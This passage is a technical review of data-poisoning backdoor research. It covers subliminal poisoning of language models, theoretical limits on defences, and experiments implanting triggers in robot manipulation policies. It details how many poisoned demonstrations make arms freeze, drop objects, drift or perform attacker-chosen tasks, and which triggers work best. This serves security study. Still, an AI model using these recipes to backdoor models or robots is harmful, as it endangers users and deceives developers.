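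Both versions therefore imply that an attacker who can't strengthen the trigger must poison a fixed fraction of the data. They explain a near-constant number of poisoned demonstrations only if the attacker can keep strengthening the trigger, or if clean data hardly varies along the trigger's direction.

On that last point, the paper's formulas are consistent with the finding by Flynn and colleagues that attacks work best in directions where the clean data varies least. Although the paper's commentary states the opposite, the required strength in its formulas is proportional to the standard deviation of the clean data in the trigger's direction. For a robot, this suggests that a word or an object that never appears in ordinary recordings would make a better trigger than an odd posture or a shade of lighting.

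### When clean data strengthens the poison

The calculations so far assume that the ordinary weights already produce the proper action, which requires training on clean data. A policy trained only on poisoned demonstrations could fit them by always performing the attacker's action, whether or not the trigger is present. Clean demonstrations of the same task rule out that solution, leaving the trigger as the only feature that can account for the attacker's action.

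Clarke and colleagues call this effect homeopathic learning, because diluting the poison makes it stronger. Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They instructed one copy to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model trained on such output from a copy of itself can still learn the copy's behavior, which researchers call subliminal learning.

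A second copy, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. With 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users added to the training data, it gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of those that didn't. The additional training steps don't explain the change, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps still gave 0% German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones never gave more than 4%.

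They found the same pattern in a small image classifier. They poisoned its training data with 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. They then tested whether the patch would also make the classifier read 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although no poisoned image showed those digits. Without added clean data, the classifier read 9.8% of these patched digits as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, that rose to 60.5%.

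The patch nearly always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean data. But without the clean data, the network also classified 83.5% of these digits as sevens when they had no patch. It had learned to label low digits as sevens, and the clean examples made it rely on the patch instead.

The classifier was also trained for a fixed number of steps, 1,500 per run with batches of 64, so each poisoned image came up about 38 times without the added clean digits and about 8 times with them. The backdoor was still stronger with the clean digits, so the number of exposures can't be the only thing that matters, at least while the network has too little contrasting data to distinguish the trigger from the task.

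#### The regression account

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Their model has one feature for the training task and one for the trigger. The two always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the penalty determines which of them the regression links to the planted trait. They assume that the network represents the task much more strongly than the trigger, which is only a name. A small coefficient on the task is then enough to explain the trait, so the regression attributes the trait to the task. The test questions mention Michael but don't involve lists of numbers, so the trait does not appear.

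Clean examples show the task without the trait and make this attribution costly. With m poisoned and N clean examples, the fraction of the trait that the regression attributes to the trigger is

L = 1 / [1 + P_trig/m + P_trig/(P_task + qN)]

The value of q runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poison to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. P_task and P_trig express the penalty on each coefficient as an equivalent number of examples without the trait, and P_task is much smaller than P_trig.

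Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with P_task = 50 and P_trig = 1,500. With these values, the formula gives L = 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated examples leaves it at 3%. They chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not evidence for the formula.

With unlimited clean data, L approaches 1/(1 + P_trig/m), which is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples and 25% for 500. The poison count therefore sets an upper limit on L that more clean data cannot raise. The small model's balance has the same expression when the penalty applies to the total error. If the penalty applied to the average error instead, P_trig would grow with the dataset, and more clean data would eventually weaken the backdoor.

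The experiments support the formula's main predictions. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones had no effect. With 500, the peak rate of German answers averaged 21% across runs, and with 1,500 it averaged 78%.

Unrelated clean data was much less useful to the attacker. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced half, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the replacement answers. For robots, this suggests that clean recordings of the same scene and task would help a backdoor attack more than recordings of a different robot in another kitchen, though Clarke and colleagues tested no robot policies.

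In training sets of 30,000 examples, the German answers were most common when about a third of the examples were poisoned, and disappeared when all of them were. The attack in *SilentCall* also had an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, since models often misfired once these outnumbered the clean ones. A large pool of clean data raises that limit.

#### Repetition and very thin poison

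Clarke and colleagues also compared repeated examples with fresh ones. Training once on 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones gave 84% German answers. Training ten times on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists gave 72% in one set of runs and 77% in another. The number of steps and the poisoned share were practically the same, so having ten times as many different poisoned lists mattered little when the model saw poisoned lists equally often. This supports measuring poison by the number of exposures in robot training, which often reuses the same few recordings many times. Repetition may add less with robot recordings, since successive frames are so alike.

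Other runs contradict the small model. With 500 poisoned examples and ten passes, there are always 5,000 exposures, so adding clean data should make no difference. Yet the highest rate of German answers fell from 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean examples to 0% and 2% with 200,000. Clarke and colleagues observe that the decline begins roughly where the average batch contains fewer than one poisoned example. Smaller batches contained even fewer and prevented the backdoor altogether, even though they resulted in more updates.

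But one poisoned example per batch is not a firm threshold. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even among 400,000 clean ones, when batches averaged about half a poisoned example. The optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, may partly explain this. In related runs, the backdoor formed with AdamW, which adapts each weight's step size to its recent slopes, but never with plain gradient descent, the method assumed in the small model.

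The regression formula doesn't account for batches or optimisers, and it also fails when there is no clean data. It predicts that poison alone never works, but training on 50,000 poisoned lists alone was enough to make a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, answer in German. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

### What the best possible defence could tolerate

All these results concern ordinary training, which treats every example alike. If a developer instead used the clean data to resist the poison, the amount of clean data would matter a great deal. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how well any such defence could work. Under the conjecture, if the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean samples to get a particular case right, even the best defence can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned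 samples in a training set of N.

Intuitively, if m of N samples are poisoned, a random draw of n samples contains nm/N poisoned ones on average. When m reaches N/n, that average is one, so a learner can no longer count on drawing n clean samples.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in several simplified classification problems. In one, the inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise them. With 1,000 equally common inputs, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 samples to have seen a particular input, and an attacker who alters about a thousandth of the training set can defeat any defence. They also prove the conjecture for classes of data that form overlapping round clouds, where the learner needs more samples as the clouds get closer together.

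If a robot task takes 50 demonstrations to learn, a dataset of 500 demonstrations of that task could tolerate on the order of 10 poisoned ones, and a dataset of a million could tolerate on the order of 20,000. But n, the number of samples needed to learn the task, counts samples from the whole pool. If the task accounts for only one in a thousand demonstrations in a mixture, a learner has to draw about 50,000 to get 50 relevant ones, and the tolerance for a million demonstrations falls to about 20. These illustrative calculations omit an unknown constant factor, but they suggest that a rare task can remain easy to attack in a very large mixture.

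As long as the mix of tasks stays the same, the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate grows in proportion to the dataset. An earlier theoretical analysis that Wang and colleagues cite similarly found that learners can in principle withstand attacks whose poison count grows more slowly than the dataset, which includes attacks with a constant count. Defences that train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote would come within a constant factor of the conjectured limit if each model learned as efficiently as possible.

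The near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues measured is thus a property of undefended training and need not hold for other kinds of training. In their experiments, a few hundred documents determined the response to a trigger because no other documents in the corpus contained it, and ordinary training has no mechanism for discounting a small minority of examples.

It is unclear how far the conjecture applies to robots. The proofs concern single classifications, whereas a policy produces a sequence of continuous actions, and an early mistake changes what it observes afterwards. To resist a backdoor, the policy must also act correctly when the trigger is present. Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned policy did worse when the instruction contained an invented word, so learning to act correctly in a triggered scene may take more clean data than learning the plain task.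 The policy would then tolerate correspondingly fewer poisoned demonstrations.

In other respects, the conjecture assumes too strong an attacker. Wang and colleagues let the attacker know the distribution of the clean data and remove samples as well as insert them, whereas a volunteer who uploads recordings can only add them. The conjecture also covers only one known test case at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that this may overestimate attackers who want to cause errors everywhere, because a single set of poisoned samples may be unable to affect many cases. A robot backdoor is an intermediate case because it has to work in many scenes, but all of them contain the same trigger.

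## How few demonstrations implant a simple fault

Experiments on robot policies have produced backdoors through ordinary training with one to ten poisoned demonstrations. These backdoors cause simple faults, making the robot freeze, let go of an object or miss it. Making a robot complete a whole task chosen by the attacker is much harder. In tests by Huang and colleagues, ordinary mixed training with five poisoned demonstrations in 500 made the robot complete such a task in only 8 to 18% of triggered episodes on average.

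### Freezing the arm

Bühler and Schutera recorded 400 demonstrations of their Lego task on an SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm, and set 80 aside for testing. They fine-tuned SmolVLA, an open policy with about 450 million parameters, on the other 320 for 100,000 steps. They then trained three copies of this policy for another 40,000 steps, with zero, one and three poisoned demonstrations added. Each copy made 120 attempts at the task, 30 with plain instructions and 90 with the invented command word at the front, middle or end of the instruction. The robot had 30 seconds in each attempt to place the brick in the square.

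With the command word present, the policy trained on three poisoned demonstrations never succeeded, and the policy trained on one succeeded in 6.7% of attempts. Success with plain instructions stayed near 50% for all three policies, but 30 attempts per policy are too few to rule out a moderate drop.

The single-demonstration result is weaker than it looks. Bühler and Schutera compare the 6.7% success rate with the 50% for plain instructions, but the unfamiliar word alone lowered their unpoisoned policy's success rate to 27.8%. The poison therefore accounts only for the drop from about 25 successes in 90 attempts to 6 (calculated from the percentages). A drop that large is unlikely to come from chance differences between attempts, but it could come from chance differences between training runs, because each figure comes from a single trained policy.

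The single demonstration also did not teach the planted behaviour. The researchers compared each policy's predictions with the recorded actions in the 80 test demonstrations, then scaled the average error so that the worst condition scored 0 and the best scored 1. With one poisoned demonstration, the policy scored 0.94 with or without the command word, so it was still predicting roughly normal movements. With three, the score fell to 0.17 and the arm went to the fixed pose. One demonstration seems to have worsened an already fragile response to a strange word, but the policy needed two or three to learn the pose.

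### Opening the gripper

In *TabVLA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced the attack called DropVLA in later versions of their study. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on their 432 Spatial demonstrations for 15,000 steps, using the OpenVLA-OFT recipe, and tested each policy in 200 simulated episodes. The trigger was a red dot in the corner of the image, the word "carefully" at the end of the instruction, or both, and it appeared once the robot had lifted an object to a set height.

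The red dot alone made the gripper open in at least 98.7% of episodes on average at all three poisoning rates reported for it. The lowest rate was 0.31%, or one or two demonstrations. The word alone worked in every episode at a 5% rate (about 22 demonstrations), but in only 66.7% at 1.25% (about five) and 31.2% at 0.31%.

These averages come from three training runs with different random seeds, and the results varied widely between runs. The standard deviations were 57.3 points at the 1.25% rate and 53.1 at the 0.31% rate. By calculation, the first figure fits two runs at almost 100% and one near zero, and the second fits one run at about 92% and two near zero. So five demonstrations produced a nearly perfect backdoor in two runs and practically none in the third, rather than a partly effective one in all three. *SilentCall* found a similar sensitivity to the random seed in language models.

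The successful visual trigger took few exposures to implant. Training used two samples per step on each of four GPUs, or 120,000 samples in total. One or two poisoned demonstrations would supply roughly 280 to 560 of these if training sampled evenly, and about half of those would carry an altered gripper command. These figures are calculated, but they suggest that a few hundred exposures can be enough when the trigger is easy to see and the fault is a single command.

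The fault also carried over between tasks. At the lowest rate, at least eight of the ten Spatial tasks had no poisoned demonstrations, but the gripper still opened almost every time. A policy trained on Spatial with the red dot opened the gripper in 96.3% of usable episodes in the Goal suite, on which it had never trained. Opening the gripper is the same command in every scene, so the policy does not have to learn a separate version for each task.

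Results on real arms vary more. Xu and colleagues tried the attack on a Franka arm running a version of π0, with a blue cube as the trigger and a 4% poisoning rate. It worked in 20% of 200 trials. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, had far more success with two industrial arms, a FANUC and an xArm 6. They altered five demonstrations, which they reported as 10% of the data, and this implies about 50 in all. The trigger was an ordinary workshop object at the edge of the workspace, and the fault was to drop the item during lifting. Across both arms and two tasks, the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 trials with the trigger, and the same policies completed the task in 37 of 40 trials without it.

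The position of the trigger in the image may explain part of this difference. The workshop object was in view of an overhead camera and presumably stayed in one place in the image, whereas the blue cube moved around in the image as the Franka arm and its camera moved. In simulation, moving the red dot from the corner to the centre of the image cut the visual backdoor's success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%, while changing its size, shape or opacity made no difference. The policy had learned to respond to a red dot only in one part of the image. The two real-arm experiments also used different policies and poisoning rates, so position is only one possible explanation.

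### Missing the object

Action chunks make another simple fault possible. Many policies express each action as a change in the arm's position, so a small error in each action adds to the errors before it. If the errors in a chunk of K actions are δ₁ to δ_K, the arm's final position is off by

E = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

An error of one millimetre per action adds up to five centimetres over a chunk of 50 actions, enough to miss a cup. A robot that used a new image for each action could correct the error along the way.

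In *SILENT DRIFT*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) taught policies to drift off course in this way as the gripper neared an object, with a small red patch in the image as the trigger. They poisoned one demonstration per task, or ten in each LIBERO suite, about 2% of the data. The attack was much more successful when policies output actions in chunks of four instead of one at a time, and longer chunks added progressively less.

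Accumulation probably also lets the attack work when the policy has only partly learned the fault. The intended drift was 30 centimetres, and a policy that learned only half of it would still miss by 15. But a half-learned command to open the gripper may not open it at all, which could be one reason the word-triggered runs in the DropVLA study either worked almost perfectly or failed.

The study defines attack success as the share of ordinary task success that disappears when the trigger is present:

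(C − T)/C

where C is the poisoned policy's clean success rate and T is its success rate with the trigger. The average was 93.2% for VLA-Adapter, a policy with half a billion parameters, and 92.7% for π0. For VLA-Adapter, this means that task success fell from 95.3% to about 6.5% (calculated).

The formula compares the poisoned policy with itself, so it does not show how much the red patch would harm an unpoisoned policy. The patch alone can't cause all the harm, because the same patch did significantly less damage when the researchers halved the amount of poisoned data.

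That halving left some tasks with no poisoned demonstration, and Xu, Shang and colleagues attribute the decline to this. But the total number of poisoned demonstrations also fell by half, which could explain the decline too. Testing ten poisoned demonstrations spread over five tasks would have separated the two explanations. Using more than one poisoned demonstration per task brought little further gain.

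If their explanation is right, the drift differs from the gripper fault, which needed no poisoned example in most tasks. This would make some sense, since the drift has to be added to a different path in each task. The number of poisoned demonstrations required would then grow with the number of tasks in the dataset, but not necessarily with the number of clean demonstrations per task, though nobody has tested this.

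#### A re-run that failed

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, re-ran both attacks on SmolVLA at a 2% poisoning rate, using two datasets from the SO-100, which is closely related to the SO-101. They concluded that neither attack succeeded. The drift attack scored 0% on both datasets. The gripper attack scored 38% and 73%, but those policies also produced the planted action on 14% and 44% of frames without the trigger, so much of the apparent success did not depend on the trigger.

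They measured success without running a robot, by giving the policy 100 held-out frames and checking whether the first action of each predicted chunk was close to the planted one. This is a poor test of a drift that builds up over a whole chunk. The red patch changed the policy's actions about twice as much on average as the gripper trigger did, but nobody knows whether a real arm would have missed as a result. Even so, the re-run is a reason not to assume that 2% works everywhere, since poisoning the same share of a different dataset, with a different policy, had a weaker or less selective effect.

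### Visible and consistent triggers

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of how visibility affects the amount of poison needed. The experiment used Car Racing, a simple driving game in which the policy receives a small image and chooses to accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. The researchers added a three-by-three-pixel patch to some of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, without changing the recorded actions. The policy learned to associate the patch with accelerating.

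With a red patch on 5% of the acceleration frames in the training data, or 2.3% of all training frames, the policy accelerated on 96.5% of test frames with the patch, compared with 30.8% without a backdoor. A less visible patch of grey noise reached only 80.4% at the same poisoning rate, and needed 20 to 25% of the acceleration frames, four or five times as many, for nearly complete control. Enlarging the red patch beyond about five by five pixels made no further difference.

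This fits the small model in the previous section, where a stronger trigger feature needs fewer exposures. The drift attack showed a milder version of the same effect. Its success in the Spatial suite fell from 95.6% to 86.7% when the red patch was only 30% opaque, but changing the patch's colour made little difference.

The Car Racing figures count poisoned frames, which can't be converted into a number of demonstrations without knowing how the frames were spread across them. The figures also measure control of a single action, not failure at the task. Accelerating on a straight road, for example, does little harm. When the researchers activated the trigger at 100 random moments, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. When they chose moments at which the policy strongly favored a different action, the score fell to −4,732.

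#### The arm's starting posture

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a robot arm's starting posture as a trigger, which can be hard to notice but is still consistent. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks on an SO-101 arm, poisoned 10% of them (about ten per task) and trained five kinds of policy for 200,000 steps each. When the arm started in the trigger posture, it failed in 89.5 to 98.3% of trials. Without the trigger, success rates were at most 3.7 percentage points lower than those of unpoisoned policies. Higher poisoning rates began to harm ordinary performance, so the researchers considered 10% the best compromise.

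Ten demonstrations is more than the red dot or the command word needed. This may be because clean data weakens a posture trigger, as it did in the small model, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Guo and colleagues also give no results for an unpoisoned policy started from the trigger posture, so it is unclear how many of the failures the unusual start caused.

Failure rates with the trigger are least informative when the task is hard. In simulated tests on LIBERO's Long suite, two of the five policies failed in 46% and 43% of episodes with the trigger, but they also failed in about half of the episodes without it. This measure therefore shows no sign that either policy acquired a backdoor.

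The posture trigger had an advantage outside simulation. Two earlier attacks that use visible objects made the real robot fail in only 36 to 76% of trials, whereas all three attacks performed about equally well in the three easier LIBERO suites. Guo and colleagues attribute this to changes in lighting, viewpoint and background, which alter how an object looks to the camera but don't change the robot's joint angles. The weak result with the blue cube on the Franka arm also fits this explanation. An attacker who tests only in simulation, with the trigger pasted into exactly the same place each time, may underestimate how many poisoned demonstrations are needed on a real robot.

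#### Consistent actions and combined triggers

A planted action also works better when it is consistent. In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues reversed every recorded movement. When they used random movements instead, SmolVLA's triggered failure rate fell from around 90% to between 68 and 76%, and its success rate without the trigger fell from around 91% to between 69 and 79%. Random movements give the policy no single response to connect with the trigger. The Lego experiment planted a single fixed pose, which is about as consistent as a behaviour can be, and this may help explain why three demonstrations were enough.

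Attacks that require several triggers at once are harder to implant. Syeda and Elmahallawy designed backdoors that respond only to a combination, such as a starting posture together with a bracketed code word in the instruction. They poisoned 20% of each LIBERO suite, or 100 of 500 demonstrations, and sampled these more often than the others during training. Even so, OpenVLA produced the planted action on only 24 to 55% of triggered test frames.

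About half of this poisoned data showed the robot acting normally when part of the combination was missing or when a second code word cancelled the attack. These examples make the backdoor more selective, but they also weaken it, much as clean demonstrations that contain the trigger do in the small model.

The same study shows how noisy these measurements can be. One of its attacks on SmolVLA scored 41%, 15%, 43%, 43% and 80% as the poisoning rate rose from 10% to 30% in steps of 5 percentage points. When results vary this much, a single run at each rate can't locate a threshold.

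### Why a word worked in one study and not in another

Bühler and Schutera implanted a command word with three poisoned demonstrations, but when Xu and colleagues used about five, the word failed in one of three runs. The difference in training length may account for much of this. Three poisoned demonstrations among 323, over 40,000 steps with eight samples each, would give about 3,000 exposures. Xu and colleagues also used eight samples per step, but they trained for fewer steps and altered only about half of the time steps in each poisoned demonstration. By the same calculation, their five demonstrations gave about 750 exposures to an altered action, and they needed 22 demonstrations to reach 3,000. With 22, the word worked in all three runs.

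This comparison assumes a batch size of eight for the Lego experiment, and a larger batch would mean proportionately more exposures. It also ignores differences in policy and learning rate. Still, it removes most of the apparent contradiction, because the three demonstrations probably produced at least as many exposures as the 22.

Chance could account for some of the rest, because Bühler and Schutera trained one policy per condition. A number of poisoned demonstrations that works in one or two training runs out of three may well work in a single run.

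The Lego test also set a lower bar, because any failure to place the brick counted as a success for the attacker. The unfamiliar word caused many such failures even without poisoning. In the gripper test, by contrast, the gripper had to open within 0.05 seconds. But the fixed pose in the policy trained on three poisoned demonstrations shows that confusion about the word does not fully explain the Lego result.

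Language may also have affected the two policies to different degrees. An unfamiliar word worsened SmolVLA's performance even before the poisoning, so its instructions clearly influenced its movements. When Xu and colleagues trained a policy with the red dot and the word always occurring together, it relied on the dot: removing the word made no difference, while removing the dot cut the attack's success to 1%. In *FlowHijack*, where the attacker controls training, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) also found text triggers less effective, and they describe VLAs as often dominated by vision.

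The choice of word may also matter, since "carefully" is ordinary English and the Lego experiment used an invented term. Xu and colleagues tried several words, and all of them worked almost perfectly. However, their results for "carefully" in this test exactly match those for the combined trigger, so the red dot was apparently present too. The test therefore doesn't show how well the other words work alone.

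Policies also seem to learn trigger words quite narrowly. The word-triggered backdoor from the Spatial suite worked in only one of 138 episodes in the Goal suite, where the instructions differ. In the re-run study, Syeda and Elmahallawy trained SmolVLA with their code word at the end of the instruction, together with a posture trigger. The planted action appeared on 67% of frames when the code word was at the end, 52% in the middle and 20% at the front. Ordinary phrases with a similar meaning never worked.

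The Lego policy was less sensitive to the word's position. It failed every attempt wherever the word appeared, although the word had always come first in training. Its predictions still departed most from normal movement when the word was at the front and least when it was at the end. A contributor who can't control how users phrase their instructions might therefore need demonstrations with several phrasings, which would raise the number required.

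### Counts and rates side by side

The table collects the data-only results. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the study's other numbers.

| Study | Trigger and fault | Poisoned demonstrations | Rate | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Word; fixed pose | 1 of 321 | 0.3%* | 6.7% task success (27.8% without poison) |
| Bühler and Schutera | Word; fixed pose | 3 of 323 | 0.9%* | 0% task success |
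| Xu and colleagues (DropVLA) | Red dot; gripper opens | 1 or 2 of 432* | 0.31% | Opened in 98.7% of episodes |
| Xu and colleagues (DropVLA) | Word; gripper opens | 1 or 2 of 432* | 0.31% | 31.2%; one run in three worked* |
| Xu and colleagues (DropVLA) | Word; gripper opens | About 5 of 432* | 1.25% | 66.7%; two runs in three worked* |
| Xu and colleagues (DropVLA) | Word; gripper opens | About 22 of 432* | 5% | 100% |
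| Xu and colleagues (real arm) | Blue cube; gripper opens | Rate only | 4% | 20% of trials |
| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues | Workshop object; item dropped | 5 of about 50* | 10% | 36 of 40 trials* |
| Xu, Shang and colleagues | Red patch; drift | 10 of about 500* | 2% | 93% of ordinary success lost |
| Syeda and Elmahallawy (re-run) | Red patch; drift | Rate only | 2% | 0% of frames |
| Guo and colleagues | Starting posture; reversed movement | About 10 of 100* | 10% | 89.5 to 98.3% of trials failed |
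| Kalra and colleagues | Red patch; accelerate | Frames only | 2.3% of frames | 96.5% of frames |

The successful attacks with known counts used between one and 22 demonstrations, at rates from 0.3 to 10%. These results don't support the idea that an attack needs the same count whatever the size of the dataset, because the datasets contained only about 50 to 500 demonstrations, so a low rate always meant a low count. Comparing the studies doesn't help much either, because they differ in robot, trigger, fault and length of training.

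None of these robot studies held the amount of poison fixed while increasing the clean data, as Souly and colleagues did for language models. The red dot would be a good trigger for such an experiment, because it worked in all three runs with one or two demonstrations.

The experiment would need two training lengths. By the exposure formula, with two poisoned demonstrations among 43,200 clean ones, the original 120,000 samples would include only about six from the poisoned demonstrations, which is almost certainly too few for the backdoor to form. Only a second run, with a hundred times as many steps, could show whether the clean demonstrations themselves weaken the backdoor.

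## Why redirecting a whole task takes more demonstrations

Making a robot pick up a different object and put it somewhere else takes a long run of correct commands, whereas making it drop something takes only one wrong command. Suppose the attacker's task has five stages (approach, grasp, lift, transport and placement) and the policy gets through each with probability q. It completes the whole task with probability q⁵, which is 77% for q = 95% but only 33% for q = 80%. The same policy can have a triggered failure rate near 100%, because the original task usually fails as soon as the arm goes for the wrong object.

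Every action also changes what the camera sees next, and a handful of poisoned demonstrations covers few of the positions the arm and object can reach. If the arm strays outside the covered positions, the most similar training examples may be clean ones, which show the ordinary task. Zhou and colleagues describe a failed episode that fits this explanation. The trigger was a packet of cookies, and the instruction was to pick up a can of soup. The policy's visual attention was at first divided between the two, but attention to the cookies faded as the gripper moved towards the soup.

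### Where the attacker's task breaks down

Huang and colleagues measured how far triggered episodes got after training with five poisoned demonstrations in the Spatial suite. They re-ran Zhou and colleagues' attack, GoBA, and BackdoorVLA, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on robot policies. Both attacks work only by mixing poisoned demonstrations with clean ones.

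With five poisoned demonstrations, the OpenVLA-OFT policies learned to reach for the trigger object but not to complete the attacker's task reliably. Under both attacks, the arm nearly always came within eight centimetres of the object. Under GoBA, the share of episodes still on course fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it, and only 7.6% of episodes succeeded. Under BackdoorVLA, the robot released the object in about 60% of episodes (a calculated figure), but the object came to rest properly on the plate in only 14.8%.

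Zhou and colleagues' other tests support this. They trained OpenVLA with one packet of cookies as the trigger, then tested it with extra packets on the table. Target success fell from 62.3% with one packet to 55.0% with two and 27.2% with three, while the triggered failure rate stayed above 95%. In many of the three-packet episodes, the arm picked up the right packet and then stopped moving. The researchers suspect that a second packet near the starting position made it look as if the packet the arm had picked up was still on the table.

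Target success also varied with the object and its appearance, even though the poisoning rate was 10% in all these tests. With a knife as the trigger, target success was only 25.6%, and in another 59% of episodes the robot touched the knife but did not finish the task. The human operators had found the knife the hardest object to grasp. With cookies in plain white packaging, target success was 77.3%.

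### From five poisoned demonstrations to fifty

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment used a box with a toxic-material label as the trigger and trained the robot to move it to the right side of the table. The poisoning rate was 10%. At that rate, poisoning a full LIBERO suite would take five demonstrations for each of the ten tasks, which works out to 50 in total. Target success averaged 97.0% on π0 and 58.4% on OpenVLA, and triggered failure rates were 100% and 98.9%, respectively. Clean success stayed about the same or rose slightly.

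OpenVLA touched the box but did not complete the attacker's task in a further 37% of episodes. It had therefore learned when to switch tasks nearly as well as π0, but performed the new task less well. It is also weaker on ordinary tasks, with an average clean success rate of 76.5% before poisoning, compared with 94.2% for π0.

LIBERO provides fifty demonstrations for each ordinary task. The attacker's task was the same in every scene, so at a 10% poisoning rate it also had fifty, though they were spread over ten scenes. With only five demonstrations, the policy has to learn a new pick-and-place task from a tenth of the usual number, and also learn when to perform it.

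Zhou and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates. At 2%, or one poisoned demonstration per task, target success fell from 84.9% to 66.5%, but the triggered failure rate was still 99.6%. At 1%, when only half the tasks contained a poisoned demonstration, target success was 22.9% and the triggered failure rate was 56.9%. The policy performed the attacker's task in response to the trigger only in the tasks that contained poison, so target success within those tasks was about 46% (calculated).

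Each of those tasks had one poisoned demonstration, as at the 2% rate, but the robot completed the attacker's task less often. Poisoned demonstrations in other tasks may therefore have helped the policy learn the movements, even though they did not teach it to respond to the trigger in a new task. The difference could also be due to chance or to which tasks were poisoned.

Huang and colleagues' re-run contradicts part of this. Their five poisoned demonstrations came from five of the ten Spatial tasks, but GoBA caused failure in 93.6% of all triggered episodes on OpenVLA-OFT. Even if those five tasks always failed, the five without poisoned demonstrations must have failed in at least 87% of episodes (calculated). The Spatial tasks share the same objects and differ mainly in their arrangement, which may explain why the failures spread to the unpoisoned tasks.

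Li and colleagues tested BackdoorVLA at three poisoning rates. They used a popcorn container and the word "magic" together as the trigger, and replaced the recorded actions with a sequence taken from elsewhere in the benchmark. On OpenVLA, average target success rose from 61.1% at a 2% rate to 75.4% at 4%, but only to 75.7% at 10%. Success in the Object suite peaked at 4%, then fell to 84.9% at 10%. In the Long suite, it rose from 7.8% to 19.2% to 49.4% across the three rates. They attribute the low success in the Long suite to its variety of tasks, which the few poisoned demonstrations could not adequately cover.

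The table compares attacks that don't require control of training. Counts marked with an asterisk assume 500 demonstrations per suite, and results are averages over the four suites unless otherwise noted.

| Attack and policy | Poisoned demonstrations per suite | Target success | Triggered failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoBA re-run by Huang and colleagues, OpenVLA | 5* | 7.7% | 94.2% |
| GoBA re-run by Huang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 17.2% | 79.5% |
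| GoBA, lower-rate test (one set of tasks) | 5* | 22.9% | 56.9% |
| GoBA, lower-rate test (one set of tasks) | 10* | 66.5% | 99.6% |
| BackdoorVLA, OpenVLA | 10* | 61.1% | – |
| BackdoorVLA, OpenVLA | 20* | 75.4% | – |
| BackdoorVLA, OpenVLA | 50* | 75.7% | – |
| GoBA, OpenVLA | 50* | 58.4% | 98.9% |
| GoBA, π0 | 50* | 97.0% | 100% |

Target success rises steeply between five and ten poisoned demonstrations. Beyond ten, the policy and the task seem to matter more than a few extra demonstrations. Small differences in these results mean little, since Li and colleagues report averages of both 48.2% and 43.2% for another policy, π0-fast, at the same 4% poisoning rate.

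The kind of trigger also mattered. BackdoorVLA worked better with the word alone (66.7% on average across three policies) than with the object alone (46.2%). The gap was widest on OpenVLA in the Goal suite, where the word gave 100% and the object 5.3%. Tasks in that suite share the same scene, and the instruction normally determines which one the policy performs, so a word may be a natural way to select another task. Li and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction when they re-ran the gripper attack, which averaged 94.9% with a word and 88.3% with a red dot. In the DropVLA study, however, the dot was the more reliable trigger at the lowest poisoning rates.

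Longer training did not reliably make up for having few poisoned demonstrations. Li and colleagues found that target success rose with the number of training steps and then fell. They attribute the fall to the policy's growing reliance on the clean data. The exposure formula alone would not predict this decline, because every extra step adds exposures. Another possible explanation is that the policy memorises the few poisoned demonstrations so closely that it performs badly whenever conditions differ from them.

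On a real Franka arm running π0-fast, BackdoorVLA reached 50% target success at a 4% poisoning rate, compared with 20% for the gripper attack on the same arm. The two attacks differed in trigger as well as behaviour, since BackdoorVLA combined a blue cube with a word and the gripper attack used the cube alone. The result therefore may not contradict the idea that whole tasks are harder to plant.

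### Conflicting updates

Besides the shortage of examples, researchers point to a conflict between the clean and poisoned data. A triggered image looks almost the same as an ordinary one but is paired with a quite different action. Until the policy can distinguish the two, parameter changes that improve its prediction for one tend to worsen its prediction for the other.

The usual measure of this conflict is the cosine similarity between two gradients, g_c for the clean data and g_p for the poisoned data. A gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the error grows fastest, and training moves the opposite way. The similarity is

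cos(g_c, g_p) = (g_c · g_p) / (|g_c| |g_p|)

At +1 the two kinds of data push the parameters in the same direction, at 0 they don't affect each other, and at −1 they push in exactly opposite directions.

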